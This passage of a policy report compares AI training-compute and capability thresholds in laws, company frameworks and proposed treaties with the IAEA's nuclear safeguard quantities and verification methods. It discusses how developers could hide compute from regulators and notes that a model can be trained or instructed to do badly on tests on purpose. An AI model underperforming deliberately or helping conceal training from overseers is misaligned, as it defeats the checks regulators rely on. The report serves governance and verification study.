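President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. This separate threshold resembled the separate kilogram figures for plutonium and uranium, and neither the European nor the state laws have copied it. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

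His administration has since opposed state rules. An order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly defers to federal law. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither appears to have become law. In November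 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, described the federal government as still working through these questions.

A White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

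Governments also keep the design basis threat for nuclear sites secret, but the table of nuclear material categories is public, so a company knows when its duties begin. An AI developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the "non-novel" threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons, and the "novel" threshold if it could help create new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the non-novel threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the novel one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted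 this judgement but doubted that tests of this sort would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

AI companies often apply stricter safeguards before they have proof that a model needs them. When Anthropic first did so, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The IAEA uses similar reasoning when it defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. But the IAEA set one figure for all plutonium, while an AI company has to decide again for each important new model, based on its own tests.

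Anthropic's safeguards included filters to block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which slows theft because the weight files are large.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two tiers, High and Critical, for models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before release if it were stolen or malfunctioned. In July 2025 OpenAI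 treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

These tiers are tied to danger more directly than a compute threshold is, but the company that sells the model also writes the test, runs it and interprets the result. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until then, the developer can face a penalty for breaking the old one.

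### Security levels for model weights

The closest counterpart to physical protection comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights and defines five security levels according to which attackers each could probably stop.

Level 1 security should stop an amateur with a few days and about $1,000. Level 2 should stop professionals who take easy opportunities, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations, which might involve a thousand specialists, several years and a billion dollars. According to the report, protecting model weights from the strongest attackers would take much more investment over the following years.

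RAND's levels describe how strong a defence is but do not specify which models need which level. They resemble a scale of nuclear design basis threats without a table of material categories. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* supplied part of the missing table by matching dangerous capabilities to RAND levels. The 2025 version recommended roughly level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

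Other companies set the boundary differently. In 2025 Anthropic did not require its stricter security to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Leaving out sophisticated insiders is a considerable gap by nuclear standards, because insiders have often taken part in thefts of nuclear material.

### The tiers compared

| Who sets the tier | Measure | Lines | What the tiers demand | Who checks | How the line can change |
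|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office | Delegated act of the Commission |
| California (SB 53) | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Model and incident reports; above the revenue line, a safety framework the company must follow | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New law, after yearly recommendations |
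| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Much as in California | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | New law |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditor, which the developer hires | New law |
| US government (June 2026 order) | Tested hacking ability | Classified | Nothing compulsory; early access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Decision by federal agencies |
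| Anthropic | Tested ability to help with chemical and biological weapons | Non-novel weapons; novel weapons | Filters against misuse and protection of weights, stronger at the higher line | Mainly the company | Company decision, with published reasons |
| OpenAI | Tested ability in three fields | High; Critical | Safeguards before release; for Critical, during development too | Mainly the company | Company decision, with published reasons |
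| RAND | Attacker that the defence can stop | Levels 1 to 5 | Stronger protection of weights at each level | Nobody, unless a company or law adopts the levels | RAND, or whoever adopts them |
| IAEA (significant quantity) | Mass of nuclear material | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | Inspections able to detect the loss of that amount | IAEA inspectors | IAEA decision; no treaty change |
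| IAEA member states (Categories I to III) | Type, amount, enrichment and radiation level | Category I from 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | Controlled access, then constant surveillance, then vetted staff and response forces | National regulator; IAEA by invitation | New edition of INFCIRC/225; treaty amendment for the Convention |

The thresholds for AI developers change much faster than the nuclear ones. New York replaced its definition of a large developer about three months after the original became law, while the IAEA has kept its significant quantities of 8 and 25 kilograms since the 1970s. Easy revision helps when the technology changes every few months, but it also gives companies more chances to lobby. In both California and New York, the revisions so far have mostly lightened developers' duties.

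## Who has proposed nuclear-style thresholds for AI?

Few authors have proposed a nuclear-style threshold for AI. Moritz von Knebel suggests a "significant quantity" of computing but does not give a figure. Many more people have called for an "IAEA for AI", an international inspectorate modelled on the agency, but they mostly borrow its mandate, legal basis or inspection methods. Those who give numbers, above all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derive them from AI models and chips rather than from the nuclear figures. None of these proposals is based on Categories I to III.

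### A significant quantity of compute

Von Knebel's *Case Study* of IAEA safeguards (undated, but citing work up to July 2023) ends with thirteen lessons for AI safety standards. One is that regulators could keep accounts of computing power, as they do for nuclear material, and base duties on the amount. Because sweeping rules could push small developers out of the market, von Knebel would exempt those who use little computing power or training data, especially if they stay below a "significant quantity", which von Knebel leaves "to be determined".

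This proposal uses the term "significant quantity" (SQ) for an exemption threshold, but an SQ exempts nobody. Exemptions come from the IAEA's separate exemption limits and small quantities protocol. An AI version of the original protocol would likewise rely on developers' own statements that they qualify.

Another of von Knebel's lessons is that rules for AI should define non-compliance, since the IAEA has no agreed definition. One possible test is whether a developer used more computing than it had declared, with a percentage margin that von Knebel does not specify. If the margin were 10 percent, a developer that declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP would break the rule by using more than 5.5 × 10^25. Like the nuclear material balance, this test compares records with a measurement and allows for some error.

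Von Knebel also wants the rules to be tailored to each AI laboratory yet universal, because equal treatment helped persuade governments to accept safeguards. These aims are in tension, as the IAEA found when Russia and others objected to its country-by-country approaches.

### Copying the inspectorate

Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, studied how inspectors had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, US-Soviet arms limits and test bans. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest inspection system for each kind had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had missed serious violations, as in Iraq. The record includes only discovered violations, but it shows that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. Baker therefore advises governments to set up a limited system for AI chips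 early, with powers they can extend quickly, and to develop ways of checking chips without exposing companies' secrets.

Baker mentions a threshold only in a footnote, as one possible trigger for requiring an independent auditor's approval before a training run. The threshold would have to change over time to keep covering high-risk development, even if better algorithms reduced the computing needed.

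In a follow-up, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues adopted the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. They assessed each method by its chance of detecting a violation quickly, its false alarms, its cost and its protection of secrets. The IAEA's advisers in the 1970s had also wanted a figure for the quantity of nuclear material, but the AI report leaves the equivalent figure to whoever writes the rules.

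Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge has proposed copying more of the nuclear institutions than anyone else in this section. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules that apply above a compute threshold of around 10^26 FLOP. Developers would first have to notify their government of large training runs. Later they might need a risk assessment, or even the government's approval, before starting. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, spread the benefits of the technology. A "Secure Chips Agreement", the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

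Belfield expects the compute threshold to rise so that it always covers only a few of the largest systems. Baker's footnote supports the opposite approach, because the computing needed to reach any given ability falls even as the largest models use more each year. A threshold that follows the largest models will therefore stop covering a dangerous ability once smaller models have it. This problem is much milder for the kilogram figures, since plutonium does not change from year to year.

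According to Belfield, the idea of an IAEA for AI spread in mid-2023, when the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and several companies and academics supported it, but nobody offered a detailed plan and critics dismissed it. Belfield answers three of their objections:

- Critics said governments did not agree on the danger, as they had for nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield replies that the leading states agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will supply evidence on how much.
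- Critics said AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts this for the finished model, but training needs huge data centres that outsiders can see and monitor.
- Critics said the IAEA had failed. Belfield considers it remarkably successful by most assessments.

The second reply depends on Belfield's stated assumption that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power. If that stopped being true, the case for these institutions would be much weaker.

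The paper's 2025 version compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report, makes the same comparison but explains why it is inexact. Chips process data, so they correspond more to centrifuges than to uranium. A count of FLOP therefore measures the work done on the data, whereas an SQ measures a stock of material. The report adds that chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and that once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without training it.

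Other authors use the comparison only to argue for control. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking where the chips are and stopping smuggling. Their argument does not depend on any particular quantity of chips.

### The agency's tools, one by one

Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looks for an AI counterpart to each. It rates the feasibility of each counterpart by how hard it would be to build, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could work. It discusses three tools in detail. Krawec takes no side on whether AI needs its own agency.

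| IAEA tool | Possible counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of published information | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more than the law requires, such as incidents and computing used | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing, an itemised list of a plant's nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

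Independent researchers could build the database without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reports depend on the companies' goodwill, which the threat of legislation might encourage. The hardware list gets a low rating because it needs a central authority that can compel companies to submit one, and none exists.

The inventory listing is the least feasible of the three tools, but it is also the one most closely tied to quantities, because in nuclear safeguards it supplies a term in the material balance. The obstacle is political. Counting chips should be technically much easier than measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because chips are separate items, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor.

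### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It was written for the governance team at MIRI, an American research institute that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

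| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only approved techniques |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility |

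MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, so that many small clusters would not escape registration. That is the amount of memory in 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

MIRI's proposed training ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. Unlike a significant quantity (SQ), which does not cap what a country may hold, MIRI's upper threshold would bar ordinary developers from training above it. The technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

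The draft has its own counting rule, as the nuclear tables do. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer would have to report the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. A developer could not lower its total by switching to a less precise format.

### Why 10^24, 10^22 and 16 chips?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest reasons for basing thresholds on computing. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it might be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate how much computing training will take before they start.

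Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need either. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the ban slightly below the computing used to train models near the leading edge in 2025, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Training a model at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

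The gap below those models is also meant as a margin for better algorithms, but it is thin. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and says more recent data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, which is more than either of those models took. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect in one to two years, so much or all of the margin could be gone by then. To limit further erosion, the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. The compute threshold would not hold for long without this ban, but the ban is probably harder to enforce, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

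The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody could stop people from using these models, but an agreement could stop large modifications.

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would not cross the lower threshold by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limit and the training limit work together, much as the IAEA combines a quantity with a time. A developer with an unregistered cluster could reach the banned amount, but only slowly enough that others would have a chance to notice.

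Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It chose the limit mainly for safety and accepted that enforcement would be imperfect. The IAEA, by contrast, weighed the cost of inspections each time it decided to keep its SQs.

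The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for their caps are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of warships; a 1974 US-Soviet limit on the size of underground nuclear tests; and the START treaty on nuclear arsenals. The SQ is not among them. They argue for using numbers because numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer words. They borrow mainly wording and structure from the nuclear system. The preamble follows that of the NPT, and the executive council is modeled on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

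They also expect a real agreement to keep such numbers out of the treaty text, as the NPT left inspection details to later agreements. They describe their own figures as guesses, much as the IAEA's advisers called the SQs provisional in 1977. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, but the change would then lapse unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

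The same thresholds can come with different duties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's draft from If Anyone Builds It, has the same FLOP limits but gives control to an international agency with a 15-member council. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer could start training if the agency had not replied within 30 days. In the version led by the United States and China, the lack of a reply would count as a refusal.

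### How far apart the numbers are

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numerical thresholds, and the others focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The four are MIRI's draft, two proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, which treats the NPT and the IAEA as one of the two strongest precedents for AI, alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

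| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the figures in the dispute over the SQ for plutonium differed by a factor of eight. Governments had built nuclear weapons and knew roughly how much material they took. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the proposed AI thresholds can't be based on a measured case and mostly reflect how much risk their proponents are willing to take.

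### The missing categories

Categories I to III have had hardly any influence on these proposals. The principle of graded protection reached AI mostly through computer security and biology. Belfield wants security to become stricter as models become more capable, but takes the grades from RAND's five security levels. The "AI Safety Levels" that companies use follow the biosafety levels of biological laboratories.

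One likely reason is that most of these authors worry about governments and large companies secretly building something dangerous. That risk resembles diversion, whereas the protection categories address theft, and outsiders who steal a model's weights do not need to train it.

### Doubts about the comparison

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology used mostly for commerce, and that it has no input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standard-setting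 bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This matters more for thresholds than their other points. The IAEA could base its significant quantity on the step to a first weapon, but if AI has no comparable step, no amount of computing is a natural place for a threshold. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could be such a step, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's draft is about that step, so much of the disagreement is over whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

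A narrower objection is about what inspectors can check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without matching the expertise of the people they inspect, whereas judging what an AI system can do may require comparable expertise. This is a strong argument against having an agency enforce capability thresholds, but a weaker one against compute thresholds, which their supporters chose partly because outsiders can count chips.

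Akash Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, considers inspection valuable but has doubts about enforcement, because the IAEA cannot punish anyone and can only report to its members and the UN Security Council. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018. When inspectors found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons, Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger action in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that an agreement on AI would last only as long as the major powers supported it, though even a few decades could be enough to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

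MIRI's draft tries to solve this problem by putting the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, in charge. But a surprise inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block one on its own territory. The other could still monitor compliance through its intelligence agencies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they checked each other's missiles by satellite.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and the war happened anyway. An inspectorate can establish the facts but cannot settle what to do about a country that breaks the rules.

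Brundage still thinks the comparison between computing and nuclear material is better than many people believe, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines they require, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This is a loose comparison because it sets companies against countries. Belfield's figures are more useful because they count manufacturers on both sides. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

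Brundage expects an agency to be able to track the ten largest data centres but to have much more trouble with the largest thousand. That is a serious problem for MIRI's 16-chip limit but a minor one for a threshold like Belfield's, which covers only a few companies. There may also be little time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that diplomats would have time to react. Brundage thinks the critical change in AI might take months, hours or even minutes, and nobody yet knows which.

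## Which features of the nuclear tiers would work for AI developers?

Exemptions for small holders, regular revision and rules for adding up separate amounts could all work for AI developers, with changes. A deadline for detection would matter more than it does for plutonium and would have to be shorter. Pairing a quantity with a measure of quality is the hardest feature to copy, because nobody can measure a model's ability as directly as a laboratory measures enrichment.

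### What the number stands for

The significant quantity (SQ) has a stated meaning and assumes that the adversary is a government making its first weapon. The European threshold ranks a model against the most advanced ones but does not indicate what harm the model could do. California's law defines catastrophic risk in detail but does not tie its figure of 10^26 to that definition.

Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, objected that neither the European threshold nor the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, answer that regulators should explain their reasoning openly and announce likely changes.

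A legislature could write a fuller definition, such as the amount of training below which it does not expect a model to give expert help with a biological weapon. Evidence for such a figure would be hard to find. The consultants who estimated the material needed for a warhead in 1967 could start from existing weapons. Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues report that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. For now, the most a government could truthfully say is that its figure picks out the largest 10 or 20 models for officials to examine. Saying so in the law would still be useful, because it would warn readers that a model below the line may be dangerous. Many writers have missed that less than one SQ of material may be dangerous too.

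Rules for AI developers should also specify which adversaries they are meant to address. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes companies that want to avoid costs or reporting, well-funded groups in permissive countries, and states with specialised laboratories. For companies and private groups, controls built into chips should make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

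The nuclear rules have separate thresholds for diversion by governments and for theft. AI regulation faces similar risks, since a developer could understate its computing and a hacker could steal a finished model. The European Union, however, uses 10^25 FLOP both for the duty to assess a model's risks and for the duty to secure it. Separate thresholds would let a regulator require good security for a model that is worth stealing but does not need a full risk assessment.

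### Quantity and quality

The category table classifies uranium by both its enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 it contains. The closest AI counterpart is "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. It is much like the effective kilogram, which adjusts the weight of uranium for its enrichment.

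The multiplier is hard to estimate. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Anson Ho guesses 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator converts this to the compute that the methods of a year earlier would have needed. The result is 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end of Ho's range, 10^26 at his central guess and 5 × 10^26 at the high end. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the same run could count as a fifth of the threshold, exactly at it or five times the threshold.

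A single multiplier would also be wrong because the efficiency gain depends on the size of the run. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which companies keep private. A formula like the effective kilogram is therefore not feasible.

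Regulators could instead use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to set developers' duties. Tested ability would then have the role that attractiveness levels have at the US Department of Energy, and like those levels, it is harder for outsiders to check than the weight of nuclear material. Erben and colleagues add that scores change with the wording of a question, that a developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, and that the tested model may differ from the released one. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators would still need compute for the early sorting.

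The nuclear table's separate rows for different materials would be easier to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, and meeting any one of them would be enough. A model trained on specialised data can be dangerous in its own field and still score poorly on general tests. Developers know what data they used, so a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the 10^23 operations in Biden's executive order, would be simple to apply.

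### Adding up the parts

For a site that holds several nuclear materials, the US formula divides the amount of each material by its threshold and adds the results. AI developers also build models from parts, and Erben and colleagues propose rules for deciding whose computing counts.

| How the developer made the model | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merged two specialised versions of one base model | The base once, plus the extra training of each version | 8 × 10^24 for the base and 1.5 × 10^24 for each version: 1.1 × 10^25 |
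| Assembled existing models into one that uses only some of its parts for each input | The largest part only | Ten models of 10^25 each: 10^25 |
| Trained a small model to imitate a large one | The small model's training and the computing used to run the large one, but not the large one's training | Training of 3 × 10^24, plus the cost of running the large model |
| Tried experiments and abandoned them | Only the final run | 2 × 10^25 of experiments and a final run of 9 × 10^24: 9 × 10^24 |

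The merged model in the table crosses the European line, although each version took only 9.5 × 10^24 operations and would not cross it alone. The US formula is also meant to catch such combinations. The rule for assembled models is more lenient. Erben and colleagues defend it by arguing that joining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but they concede that a developer could use it to hide computing and that regulators might then have to add up all the parts. The nuclear precedent supports adding them up from the start, although this would also catch some harmless combinations.

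Distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another, is harder to deal with. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it imitated with about 3 percent of the training compute. That ratio may not hold at larger scales, but if it did, a copy of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. Regulators could count the large model's training compute as well, but developers often train on text from many models whose compute they do not know.

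A developer can also spread its computing across several cloud providers. Each provider sees only the work on its own chips, so only the developer knows the total. Regulators could ask the providers for their records, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments.

### A year of chip logs

An inspector can count chips, so some advocates of compute accounting treat them as the easy case, but it is harder to determine what computation the chips performed.

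Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100 chips, about as many as xAI had installed at its Memphis site by July 2024. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so together they could perform about 3 × 10^27 in a year. Suppose also that its logs are accurate to 1 percent, the standard the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant's annual balance.

| | Plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of spent fuel | 100,000 H100 chips |
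|---|---|---|
| One year's throughput | 8,000 kg of plutonium | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Error of 1 percent | 80 kg | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The threshold | 8 kg (one SQ) | 10^25 FLOP (EU) |
| Error as a multiple of the threshold | 10 | 3 |
| Smallest amount the balance would reliably reveal | 263 kg | About 10^26 FLOP |

The last row uses the same factor of 3.29 for both, treating the 1 percent as one standard deviation. In each case the error is larger than the threshold. When the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant exceeds one SQ, the operator may have lost nothing but cannot prove it from the accounts. Similarly, the company in the example could not prove from its logs alone that nobody had used its chips for a hidden training run above the European threshold, or even for one several times larger.

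The illustration uses the chips' top speed, but in practice training reaches 20 to 60 percent of it. At those speeds, the error would be between 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still around the European threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26.

Chips have one advantage over plutonium because a data centre could total its logs every week without stopping work. The error in a weekly balance would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the balance would reliably reveal an unrecorded burst of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. Frequent balances would be much worse at revealing a small loss spread over many months, as they are at a reprocessing plant. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over the year, for example, would use only about 0.3 percent of the chips' capacity.

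Computing also has the disadvantage of leaving nothing behind to measure again. Plutonium stuck in a pipe can still be measured when someone cleans the pipe, but if a developer's logs are wrong, nobody can go back and count the operations it ran last year.

Present methods have errors much larger than 1 percent. Erben and colleagues report that estimates based on chips and estimates based on a model's design can differ by up to a factor of two. One method could therefore put a run at 7 × 10^24 and the other at 1.4 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap between the two as evidence of cheating only if it was implausibly large, more than tenfold. Collecting the logs is also difficult because some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that companies report averages instead of a record for every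 chip.

The main finding of Ansari's hardware paper is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. According to the paper, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has built an independent technical means of checking them. H100 chips already count their operations, but the designers meant the counters for debugging and did not protect them against an operator who wants a false reading. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

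Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are a little more hopeful. They judge that rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today, but that five years of serious effort could change this, even if algorithms improve quickly and training moves to many small sites. The two estimates are similar, and under either one verification would come too late to help a regulator in 2027.

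The count of the chips themselves also has a gap. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that governments could trace most of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the example. This gap comes from not knowing who owns the chips rather than from measurement error, so it resembles undeclared material more than MUF. As in Iraq, better accounting at declared sites would not reveal it.

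### How soon should anyone notice?

The IAEA's timeliness goals are based on how long a state would need to convert diverted material. For AI, the useful period to measure is the training run, because a finished model needs little or no conversion. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the two legal thresholds at 40 percent of top speed.

| Chips (H100) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
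|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A regulator who checked the largest cluster monthly, as inspectors check a store of separated plutonium, could learn of a training run nearly four weeks after it crossed the EU threshold. Training might still be under way, since it usually takes two to four months for a leading model. With the early notice that Erben and colleagues propose, the regulator would not have to rely on an inspection catching the run in time. The AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a developer knowing that its model will cross the threshold.

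These deadlines apply to the company, whereas the IAEA's timeliness goals apply to its inspectors. Although an honest developer will meet the deadlines, a dishonest one will not send a notice. To match the timeliness goal, the regulator would have to commit to finding an undeclared training run within a set time.

Large sites would be the easiest to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. Clusters that are hard to see also train models slowly, which gives investigators months to find them by other means, but only as long as a dangerous model needs something like 10^25 FLOP to train.

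### How much doubt is acceptable?

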